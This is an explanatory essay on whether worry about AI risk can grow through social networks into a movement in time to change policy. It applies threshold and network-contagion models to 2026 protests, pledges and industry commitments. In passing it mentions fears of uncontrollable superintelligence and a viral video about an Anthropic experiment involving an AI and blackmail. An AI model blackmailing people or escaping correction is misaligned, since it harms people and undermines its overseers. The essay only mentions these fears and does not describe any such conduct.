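# Can concern about AI risk spread through social networks fast enough to matter?

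## What has to spread, and what it has to change

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. A growing number of people want governments to slow or stop these efforts. Many of them expect worry about AI to spread from person to person until it becomes a mass movement that forces governments to act. Whether that can happen before the most dangerous systems exist depends on how behaviour spreads through a population, how long governments take to respond and how fast AI improves.

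The gravest fear is loss of control, in which a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, pursues aims nobody can correct and humanity may not survive. Many people who want limits on AI have more immediate worries. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the site of a campaign led by popular YouTube creators, lists scams, deepfakes and surveillance alongside AI-designed pandemics and extinction. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable models. Some of the alarm comes from inside the industry. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were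 "gambling with our lives".

These people think time is short largely because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. They expect that once this begins, AI will advance faster than any legislature can respond. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* quotes a protester at a march of several hundred people in London in November 2026. The protester cited experts who think AI could pass human level and reach superintelligence within a year or two.

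### Concern, salience, participation and policy

"Spreading concern" can mean four things. Concern is the share of people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI, or about AI threatening humanity. Salience is how high people rank the issue against others when they vote, donate or name the country's problems. Participation is visible action that takes effort or sacrifice, such as marching, striking, boycotting, resigning or contacting a legislator. Effect on policy is a change in what companies or governments do that would not have happened otherwise.

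Suppose drivers speed past a primary school. In a survey, nine in ten parents call the street dangerous, but at that month's council election they vote on rents and bin collections, so concern is high and salience is low. Then a van knocks a boy off his bicycle, and everyone names the street as the town's worst problem. Yet only eleven people attend the council meeting, because it is on a weeknight and parents have to put their children to bed. By spring, two hundred parents are blocking the road every Friday, but the council says the road belongs to the county, which has already committed its budget for the year. Policy can also change with little public concern or protest. If a county engineer had read the accident figures and put in a speed bump, the street would have become safer without either.

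AI shows similar gaps. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported wide support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Six weeks later, a new campaign group called a national walkout, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United among its partners. San Francisco was one of 50 cities and campuses with rallies that day, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported a crowd of about two dozen outside OpenAI's office there. One rally isn't enough to estimate turnout for the whole day, but even if the average site had drawn ten times as many people, the total would have been about 12,000, fewer than one American in 25,000.

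Even the level of concern depends on the question asked. *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson's case for public campaigning from about early 2025, cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. In it, 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. Assessing a claim about "the public" therefore requires knowing which of the four quantities the evidence measures. The usual mistake is to treat a percentage of survey respondents as evidence that a crowd will turn out.

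### How joining spreads

A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must already have joined before that person joins. A parent who will stand in the road once ten others are there has a threshold of ten. A cascade is a chain in which each person who joins raises participation to someone else's threshold, so that person joins too.

Simple contagion needs only one contact. News of the accident spreads this way, as a cold does. Complex contagion needs reinforcement from several contacts, and risky or demanding behaviour tends to spread this way. For example, most parents will not block traffic because one acquaintance did, but they may if four friends do.

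The difference affects what audience figures mean. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the British campaign group ControlAI drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. A view is one contact, which can inform someone and perhaps worry them. But if marching spreads by complex contagion, 1.6 million viewers who do not know one another may produce very few marchers.

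### What would count as mattering

Effects on policy vary so much in strength that a claim of "making a difference" means little unless it specifies the effect. From weakest to strongest, the possible effects are a company's voluntary delay, voluntary commitments to a government, a binding national law and an international agreement.

At the end of 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A company can end such a delay whenever it likes.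 This one is also hard to credit to a movement, because Amodei's stated reasons were the model's security and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend.

Commitments to a government at least put several rivals under the same promise. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to deadlines for it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the September accord as a decision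 to stay with self-regulation.

A binding law applies even to companies that would never have volunteered. After the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, asked every country to require licences before AI systems are developed and before they are released, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). But laws can be weakened after they pass. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 with transparency rules that safety advocates had championed, and by late 2025, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, it was preparing to weaken and postpone those rules.

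The case for ranking an international agreement above any national law is that the slowdown needed may last longer than the US lead over China. Amodei writes, in an essay excerpted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than that lead allows, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. If Lifland is right, a movement could win a strict American law and still not reduce the risk enough, but it would need to achieve much less if Amodei is right that good choices can make the risks very small without a pause. Governments have so far produced only the beginnings of an agreement. Twenty-two countries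 declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, but in the same week, as Aguirre's institute recorded, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

### The time test

The hope of a mass movement comes down to one comparison:

*time to reach the needed level of participation + policy lag < time left before the capability arrives*

The policy lag is the time between a movement's peak participation and the first binding change it helps bring about. The calculation has to specify an AI capability, such as carrying out AI research without people, because different capabilities will arrive at different dates. It also has to specify the outcome, because a treaty may need more people, and more years after the peak, than a national law. Campaigners often take the share of people needed from research on other subjects (25% of a group or 3.5% of a population),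 and those figures need checking before they are used.

To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people take part today, a law needs a million, and participation doubles every six months. A hundredfold rise takes between six and seven doublings, or about 3.3 years. With a policy lag of two years, the law is in place after 5.3 years, which is soon enough if the capability is eight years away but too late if it is four. If participation doubles every three months instead, the law is in place after about 3.7 years, just before the four-year date. Even faster growth could save only part of the 1.7 years that the rise in participation now takes, because it wouldn't shorten the policy lag.

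A movement can therefore win too late to matter. British campaigners formed the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Transformer points out that a similar wait would be too long for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

Every term in this comparison is uncertain, so the answer is a probability. The same event can also change more than one term. A frightening advance in AI may bring people onto the streets sooner, but it may also mean that less time is left than people thought. Even a weak outcome can add some time, though a company's six-week delay adds at most six weeks, and less if its rivals carry on. The estimate is most likely to go wrong when the meaning of a term changes partway through, for instance when someone counts the months to a large petition and then claims that a treaty is within reach. Writing down the outcome,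 the capability and the level of participation before looking up any dates prevents most of these errors.

### Mass outreach or elite persuasion

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether a mass movement is the right response. Wilson calls a massive global movement "essential", arguing that competition will keep companies from slowing down voluntarily, that safety research cannot catch up without more time, and that only governments under public pressure can provide that time. To show that opinion can shift, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts on AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the task, and 79% said that it had made them more concerned. This is weak support for a movement, because the study had no comparison group, 20 of the participants were friends and family, and everyone answered immediately after reading a text whose purpose was obvious. The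 study also did not follow up with participants to see whether their concern lasted or led to action.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is better evidence of speed. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) takes it as a model. The campaign called for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The defence analyst Randall Forsberg published the proposal in 1980. That year 59% of voters in three Massachusetts districts approved it, and in June 1982 about a million people rallied for it in New York. Lovely credits the simplicity of the demand and a coalition that ranged from Catholic bishops to retired admirals. The case shows that participation can grow enormously in two years, but it covers only one term of the time test, because mass participation still has to lead to a treaty.

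Speed is also an argument for working quietly with elites. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that lobbying policymakers is faster than changing public opinion, and that officials already deal with biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand. Insiders can point to results. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI with transparency requirements, and Britain had set up a government institute to test AI models. But President Trump rescinded the order, and later officials can quietly reverse policies won without public attention.

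Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, goes further and expects a popular movement to do harm. Leicht argues that useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, while movements hold on to their demands. A pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be unworkable now. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Louder causes would take over the movement, and politicians would learn to dismiss real public feeling as the product of donors' money. Leicht's main evidence is the 2025 vote in which 99 senators struck down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws because, in Leicht's view, they were persuaded that the opposition was genuine. But the vote also counts against Leicht's argument, since public feeling changed policy within months.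 The objection about outdated demands is also weaker against a plain "freeze" than against a technical limit.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First draws the opposite lesson about coalitions in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. McCoy says that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the constituencies that take part will shape the result. On this view, jobs, children and data centres are the issues that draw large crowds to protests, and people worried about extinction need those protesters as allies more than the protesters need them. Events in April 2026 give some support to Leicht's worry about guilt by association. After an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", although PauseAI had condemned the attack.

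Others object that the alarm is misleading. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Team Human notes that by the autumn the heads of the four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. This makes it harder to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders, but it does not settle how likely extinction is. There is also an incentive to exaggerate. One YouTube creator told the Inquirer that a video about an experiment at Anthropic had flopped until "murder" replaced "blackmail" in its title, and that it then reached 10 million views.

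A position between the two camps is to fit the message to the audience. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits ControlAI's team of three with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about extinction, but calls extinction the wrong frame for building public pressure. It cites a survey of over 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings of catastrophe multiplied. Much else changed in those years, so the fall does not prove that the warnings put people off, but it gives some reason to doubt that more warnings produce more concern.

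## Estimating a cascade from people's thresholds for joining

Anyone who expects worry about AI to grow into a mass movement is predicting a cascade. The usual tool for estimating how far a cascade will go is the threshold model from sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers decisions with two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, in which the costs and benefits depend on how many others have joined. For example, a rioter in a large crowd is less likely to be arrested than one who acts alone. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, since one may be furious but afraid of the police and the other only mildly annoyed but fearless.

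### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That makes one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 people have joined.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds differ by only one person in 100, and their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

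It is easy to make the same mistake about AI protests. The two dozen people who rallied outside OpenAI's office during the national walkout could have come from a city where almost nobody would ever march, or from one where thousands were waiting for a slightly bigger crowd. Turnout also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Granovetter calculated what would happen if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city whose people had evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would contain one starter but nobody willing to join a lone rioter. Half the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, even though all came from the same population. This is a reason to collect turnout from all 50 walkout sites before judging how ready the public is to protest.

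### The general rule

Let *r* be the share of people taking part, and let *F(r)* be the share whose threshold is at most *r*. Everyone in that second group will take part at the next step, so:

*participation at the next step = F(r)*

Participation stops changing when *r = F(r)*.

A graph can show where that happens, with present participation on the horizontal axis and participation at the next step on the vertical axis. The curve *F(r)* rises from left to right because a bigger crowd satisfies more people's thresholds. Along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, participation at the next step equals present participation. Participation grows where the curve is above the diagonal. It shrinks where the curve is below, provided that people go home when the crowd is too small for them. P2P Foundation's *Thresholds and abrupt social change* uses such a curve for a community in which 10%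 will turn out whatever the others do. At 10% participation, about 14% of people have a low enough threshold to join, and at 14% about 19% do. Participation keeps rising until the curve meets the diagonal.

A crossing is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. If a few extra people join, the crowd is still too small to keep them and they leave, and if a few people leave, others replace them. An unstable crossing, where the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it, is a tipping point. Participation slightly below that level falls back, while participation slightly above it climbs to the next stable crossing. The tipping point depends on the whole spread of thresholds, so the model gives no reason to expect the same percentage in every population or for every kind of action.

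### A small shift and a large jump

Evenly spread thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. The standard deviation measures how widely thresholds vary. When it is small, few people have very low thresholds and the riot stalls. As Granovetter raised it towards 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. The cumulative curve no longer met the diagonal at the low end, which means that more people were willing to riot than were already rioting, so the riot kept growing until almost everyone had joined.

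Moving the average has the same effect. Suppose the standard deviation is 12, and compare a crowd whose average threshold is 25 with one whose average is 24. Applying the rule round by round, starting from nobody, gives these numbers of people out of 100:

| Round | Average threshold 25 | Average threshold 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 11 |
| 12 | 4 | 19 |
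| 13 | 4 | 35 |
| 14 | 4 | 82 |
| 15 | 4 | 100 |

After three rounds the two crowds differ by one person, and few surveys are precise enough to distinguish an average of 24 from an average of 25. The first crowd also has a tipping point at about nine people, so if ten turned up together, by chance or by plan, nearly everyone else would eventually follow.

This makes doubling times unreliable in the time test. The second crowd takes about five rounds to double early on and later more than doubles in one round, so a forecast from its early growth would put the mass movement much too late. The same method applied to the first crowd would predict a mass movement that never comes. The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. That depends on how long people need to see who has joined and act on it, which may be minutes in a riot. If the rounds are marches held every three months, the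 second crowd takes three and a half years to get from its first march to its fifteenth.

### Hidden opinions

Thresholds are hardest to observe where people conceal what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Someone who hates a government may praise it in public because they could lose their job or their freedom for opposing it openly. In Kuran's account, each person weighs the penalty for speaking out, which falls as open opposition grows, against the discomfort of hiding their views. A person's threshold is the size of opposition at which the discomfort outweighs the penalty. Private discontent can deepen for years and lower many thresholds while nobody visibly changes sides, because too few people are willing to go first. Then a minor event adds a few open opponents, and the rest follow quickly.

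Kuran used this account to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including leading dissidents. It also explains why such revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the government has fallen, people who opposed it can say so, and its former supporters have a reason to claim they did too.

How much of this applies to AI depends on who is speaking. Ordinary people lose little by telling a pollster that AI worries them, and many do, so the general public probably isn't hiding much concern. Employees of AI companies have salaries and careers at stake. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before writing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton had planned to explain the decision at some point, but wrote that Coxon's resignation that week "made me want to say more now". That fits a threshold for speaking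 publicly, although Coxon's resignation can't explain Benton's departure, which came first.

Kuran's theory is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim that a silent majority is about to reveal itself. One check is to compare what employees say in an anonymous survey with what they will sign publicly. If they express no more alarm anonymously than they do in public, there is little hidden concern for a cascade to reveal.

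### Alarms that feed on themselves

Beliefs about a danger can also cascade. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argue that people tend to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Each public warning makes the danger easier to recall, so more people find it plausible and repeat the warning. Some do so because they take other people's alarm as information, and others because open doubt would make them look callous. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns that set off such cascades may bring benefits. But because they worry about the harm, they propose shielding civil servants from mass demands and giving the public a database of scientific findings on risk.

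Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticise Sunstein's reliance on experts. They argue that rules about risk also endorse one contested vision of society over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this choice. They propose looking for procedures that respond to the public and are still rational. The dispute bears on how governments should respond to a wave of alarm about AI, but neither side treats the size of a wave as proof of the danger.

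In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) applies the idea to Coxon, whose post passed 100 million views within days. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about a million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the larger audience does not make Coxon more credible than Sharma. Lichtenberg also thinks opposition to data centres had prepared people to listen.

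An availability cascade raises concern, and worried people may be willing to march with fewer others. But memories of a warning fade when other news replaces it, so thresholds estimated from a survey at the peak of attention may be too low a few months later. Surveying the same people again would show how much their thresholds had changed.

### Evidence on thresholds for AI

To forecast AI protest, we need to know people's thresholds and what they believe others think and do. Research on climate policy suggests that those beliefs can be badly wrong. *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*, an interview in Scientific American, reports that about 80% of Americans at least broadly favour siting new wind and solar power, while people guessed that only 43% did. Sociologists call this shared misjudgement pluralistic ignorance.

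There is little evidence on whether people misjudge opinion about AI. *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future* (2025) compares what Americans support with what they think others support, and it counts advanced AI among the threats to humanity's future. But it covers protecting the future in general, so a gap between actual and perceived support would not prove that people underestimate support for limits on AI. A survey could test this directly by asking only whether respondents support a pause in AI development and what percentage of Americans they think support one.

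Suppose that test found 68% support, the figure Common Dreams reported for the pause bill, while people's average guess was 40%. Publicising the true figure might embolden politicians and persuade some people that a march would not be a fringe event. It would have less effect on people who are waiting to see others in the street, because the model's thresholds are based on how many people have joined, not how many agree.

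Conditional pledges come closer to measuring thresholds. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects pledges to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The pledges take effect only if 100,000 people make them. The organisers would then aim to give at least a month's notice, and they will turn to other strategies if they never reach that number. They set the condition because they think a small march can send the wrong message. On 31 May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges and 1,896 sign-ups for notifications.

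In theory, a pledge can restart a stalled cascade. In the crowd where one person broke a window and nobody followed, all 100 people could sign a promise to join once enough others had signed. Everyone's condition would then be met at the same moment, and all of them would act, even though nobody has a threshold of 1. Signing is easier than marching, but it has thresholds too, because people may not bother with a pledge that looks hopeless. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, the page's designer appealed for signatures when the count stood at 711. The designer hoped to pass 1,000, the lowest number at which visitors might start to think the march could happen.

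If the count of 711 dates from February 2026, as a comment on that appeal does, pledges grew by nearly half in three or four months. If they kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach 100,000 in 2029 or early 2030. If the same number of people signed each month instead, it would take about 80 years. Two counts are too few to tell which pattern is right. Both also came before Coxon's resignation, so they are poor evidence of how many people would sign in December.

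A pledge with a single target also measures only one point on the curve. One reader of the appeal would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. Another wanted to begin with 10,000, and cited Moscow in 2011, where a rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people led to a larger one once people saw that attending was safe. The page's designer disagreed, expecting a march of 10,000 to take about as much work as one of 100,000. Organisers could instead ask each supporter for the smallest march they would join. The answers would trace out *F(r)* directly, at least among supporters.

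Similar pledges exist for other kinds of action. Spartacus.app lets people commit to a collective action if a set number of others do too, and its developers have turned to AI safety. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that employees promise to stop advancing AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every leading company sign. The first step would be to survey employees on which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign publicly.

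Marchers in San Francisco in July 2026 demanded a promise of this kind from the chief executive of every major AI lab, to pause if all the others credibly commit to do the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that a conditional promise isn't necessarily easier to obtain than an unconditional pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. It is easier to check whether enough people have pledged to march, because organisers can count names.

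### How the estimate goes wrong

Researchers rarely measure thresholds before people act. Instead, they usually infer them afterwards from the order in which people joined, so the eleventh person to join gets a threshold of ten. Thresholds inferred this way will always reproduce the original cascade, but they can't predict another one unless they also depend on something observable, such as age or occupation.

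Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to relate women's characteristics to their thresholds, then predicted how many women would adopt family planning in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, but this overstates its ability to forecast, because researchers could not have recorded some of the characteristics before the period studied. A similar test for AI would need dated records of who joined each protest and separate estimates for each kind of action, because a person's threshold for signing a petition is a poor guide to their threshold for striking. A model with bad thresholds will fit one protest well and miss the next. A forecast is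 also suspect if moving the average threshold by a single point changes the predicted turnout from a handful of people to everyone.

Fewer people act than say they will. The designer of the march page expected many people who pledged to mean only that they would make a good-faith effort, and one reader said that fewer than half of all dates would be possible even with 30 days' notice. A forecast that ignores this can be wrong by much more than the shortfall itself. In the crowd with an average threshold of 24, everyone eventually joins if people do what they said. If only one person in five does so when the time comes, participation settles at about one person in 200, rather than one in five, because each missing marcher also fails to bring out others. The error appears in the first round, when turnout is well below the number of people who said they would go regardless of the crowd. Organisers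 can estimate the share of people who will follow through by comparing pledges for a small local event with attendance.

The march pledge could instead lead to an undercount of people willing to march, because several readers agreed with its demand but not with its statement that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence. A march with a broader message might draw people who haven't signed the pledge.

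People who act at the same time may be responding to the same event instead of to one another. Granovetter borrowed the sociologist Max Weber's example of a street full of people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. A frightening AI incident could similarly bring many people out to protest at once. Protests would then start almost simultaneously in places that have little contact with each other, and early turnout would not predict who joined later. An analyst who mistook this surge for a cascade would expect the protests to keep growing after the news had passed.

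Granovetter's basic model also assumes that everyone responds to the same total number of participants. If everyone misjudges that total by the same amount, the analyst can correct for it. But people usually see only a few colleagues and friends, a local crowd or a selection of videos, and friends may influence them more than strangers do. Records of who joined and when would then show participation following the number of local or personal contacts already involved more closely than the national total. Towns with similar levels of concern would have very different turnouts, and a national forecast could be wrong in most of them.

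## Checking whether the network will carry it

When people decide whether to join a movement based on how many of their own contacts have joined, instead of total turnout, the movement can stall even though many people would join a larger crowd. The people most ready to join next may not know anyone who has already joined. A forecast therefore has to account for who knows whom as well as how cautious people are.

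### People whom a single contact can move

The sociologist Duncan Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each person a number of contacts, *k*, and a threshold, φ, which is the fraction of those contacts who must join first. Suppose φ is 0.18 for everyone. Somebody with four contacts joins as soon as one of them does, since one in four is 25%. Somebody with ten contacts waits, since one in ten is only 10%. One participant can move a person only if

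*k ≤ 1/φ*

With φ = 0.18, that means people with five contacts or fewer. Watts calls them vulnerable.

A movement that starts with one person in a large population has to spread through vulnerable people at first, because hardly anyone will know two participants. If the vulnerable people mostly know others who won't budge, the movement dies out. A global cascade, meaning one that reaches a sizeable share of a very large population, needs enough vulnerable people who know one another. Each time the movement reaches someone new, that person either stays out or joins and exposes their other *k* − 1 contacts. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) calls the average number of newly exposed contacts the branching parameter, κ, and it must exceed 1:

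*κ = Σ k(k − 1) p(k) F(1/k) / z > 1*

Here *p(k)* is the share of people with *k* contacts, *F(1/k)* is the share of people whose threshold is at most 1/*k*, and *z* is the average number of contacts. The extra *k* is there because people with many contacts turn up more often as somebody's contact.

If links form at random and φ = 0.18, κ is about 1.7 when people average four contacts, 1.3 with five and 0.9 with six. More friendships can therefore stop a cascade, because each participant becomes a smaller share of everyone's contacts. Too few friendships also stop it, because the network splits into small groups when people average fewer than about one contact.

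Near the upper limit, large cascades are possible but very rare. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people who averaged 6.14 contacts (in small networks, cascades can occur slightly past the theoretical limit). Only one trial produced a large cascade, which spread to the whole network. Once enough vulnerable people have joined, better-connected people see several participants at once and follow. A string of failed AI protests, like a single small rally, is therefore weak evidence about the next one.

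### A ring where everyone needs two

In real networks, two friends of the same person often know each other, a feature that Watts's random networks lack. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) studied networks full of such overlaps, beginning with a ring.

In a simple example, 1,000 people stand in a circle, numbered in order. Each knows the two nearest people on either side and will march once two of those four are marching. Persons 1 and 2 start. Person 3 knows both of them and joins in the first round. Person 4 knows 2 and 3 and joins in the second. Person 5 knows 3 and 4 and joins in the third. The same happens in the other direction, starting with person 1000. The march gains two people per round and includes everyone after 499 rounds.

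If the link between persons 1 and 3 is replaced with a link between 1 and 500, person 3 sees only one marcher, person 2, and stays at home. Person 4 also sees only person 2, and nobody further along sees any marchers, so the spread stops there. Person 500 sees one marcher but needs two, so the new link doesn't spread the march either. The march can still reach person 3 by going round the other way, which takes about twice as long. But if a second link elsewhere on the ring is rewired, the march can't reach anyone beyond the two breaks unless a pair of new links happens to carry it across. With 20 of the ring's 2,000 links rewired at random, a rough calculation suggests that a march would reach only about 100 people on average.

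If one marching contact were enough to make someone march, the same rewiring would help the march spread. The march would reach everyone in the original ring in about 250 rounds, and the link from 1 to 500 would start a new branch on the far side without blocking the spread elsewhere.

Centola and Macy explain the difference by the width of a bridge, which is the number of links that connect one neighbourhood to the next. If each person has *z* contacts, the widest bridge on a ring has *z(z + 2)/8* links. If each person joins only after *a* contacts have, the contagion needs a bridge of *a(a + 1)/2* links. On the ring of marchers both numbers are three, so the bridge is only just wide enough. A useful shortcut would also need three links that land in the right places, which random rewiring almost never produces. Larger circles of friends leave more margin. If everyone knows the five nearest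 people on each side, a bridge has 15 links and the march still needs only three.

Rewiring can also help a complex contagion, up to a point. Centola and Macy simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each. When thresholds were low, a moderate number of random links sped up the spread. But a contagion that people caught only after two neighbours had adopted it went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing once about a tenth of the links were random. In a network with a few hubs and many people who had fewer than five contacts, it mostly failed once more than one link in a thousand was random.

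Anyone applying these models to AI protest has to assume either that people join once a fixed fraction of their contacts have joined or that they join once a fixed number have. A fraction suits decisions in which people who stay out also exert influence. If two members of a team of 12 resign, for example, each remaining member is also influenced by the others who stayed. A number suits a march if people care about having two friends to go with and ignore everyone who isn't going. Extra contacts make a fixed number easier to reach but a fixed fraction harder. Researchers can find out which applies by surveying people with small and large circles of friends and asking how many of those friends would have to go before they would go themselves.

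### Why a warning travels further than a march

A long tie links people whose other contacts do not overlap, such as cousins in different cities. Granovetter argued in 1973 that anything that spreads will travel further through such ties, because close friends mostly repeat what a person already knows. Centola and Macy accept this for news. Someone who hears from one cousin that an AI researcher has resigned can pass it on.

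They give several reasons besides safety in numbers why one contact may not be enough to spread costly or risky behaviour. A strange claim is easier to believe when it comes from separate people, and friends who join make a movement look respectable. Excitement also builds when people gather. Complex contagion depends on the number of different people, so ten reminders from the same cousin count as one source.

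Historical cases fit this account. Recruitment to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, worked best where people lived close together. The early Swedish labour movement spread from one residential area to the next, and student dissent in China spread through dormitories. But Centola and Macy knew of no direct test of whether movements need wide bridges, and people who live close together also see more of each other, which could also explain the pattern. Wide bridges can also span long distances, and *Complex contagions* (2022) describes them forming this way on sites such as Facebook.

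### The dispute over long ties

The march stops spreading around the ring because person 3 never joins when only one contact is marching. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, instead let a person with only one participating contact join with a small probability, *q*, in each round. A break in the ring then only delays the march, because person 3 joins eventually. As the stretch of marchers grows, more long ties lead out of it. In time, two of these ties reach the same distant person, who joins and starts a new stretch.

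Spreading around the original ring of *n* people takes *n*/2 rounds. When Eckles and colleagues keep everyone's links to their immediate neighbours and replace the rest with random ones, the time is roughly proportional to √*n*/*q*. For large populations, rewiring therefore speeds up the spread if *q* is well above 1/√*n*, which is 0.1% for a million people. In their simulations with 1,000 people, rewiring helped once *q* exceeded 0.74%.

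They also simulated contagions on real networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from Facebook at American colleges. In every set of networks, rewiring a tenth of the links shortened the average time to reach 90% of people. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more links between people with friends in common.

Centola and Macy had also tried letting chance affect who joins, and rewiring still slowed the spread and eventually prevented it. They attributed this to participants being able to drop out again, which participants in Eckles and colleagues' model cannot do. So the disagreement is partly about whether people who join with little support stay. Someone who goes to one march with a single friend may skip the next, while someone who resigns can't easily reverse the decision.

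*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) treats the dispute as a question of degree. Random links reach more people, while overlapping links give each person more reinforcement. In the paper's model, each contact persuades a person with probability *p₁* until the number of participating contacts reaches a threshold, and with probability *p₂* from then on. The study compared clustered and random networks for every combination of the two probabilities in which *p₂* was at least as high as *p₁*. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustering carried the behaviour to at least 5% more of the population in only 22% of combinations. Reinforcement also had to nearly double the chance of joining, which is more than most studies of real behaviour find.

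The 22% is a share of the combinations in a model, so it doesn't give the probability that a real movement benefits from clustering. Clustering helps when *p₁* is close to zero and *p₂* is high, which may be true of quitting a well-paid job but is less likely to be true of joining a legal march on a Saturday.

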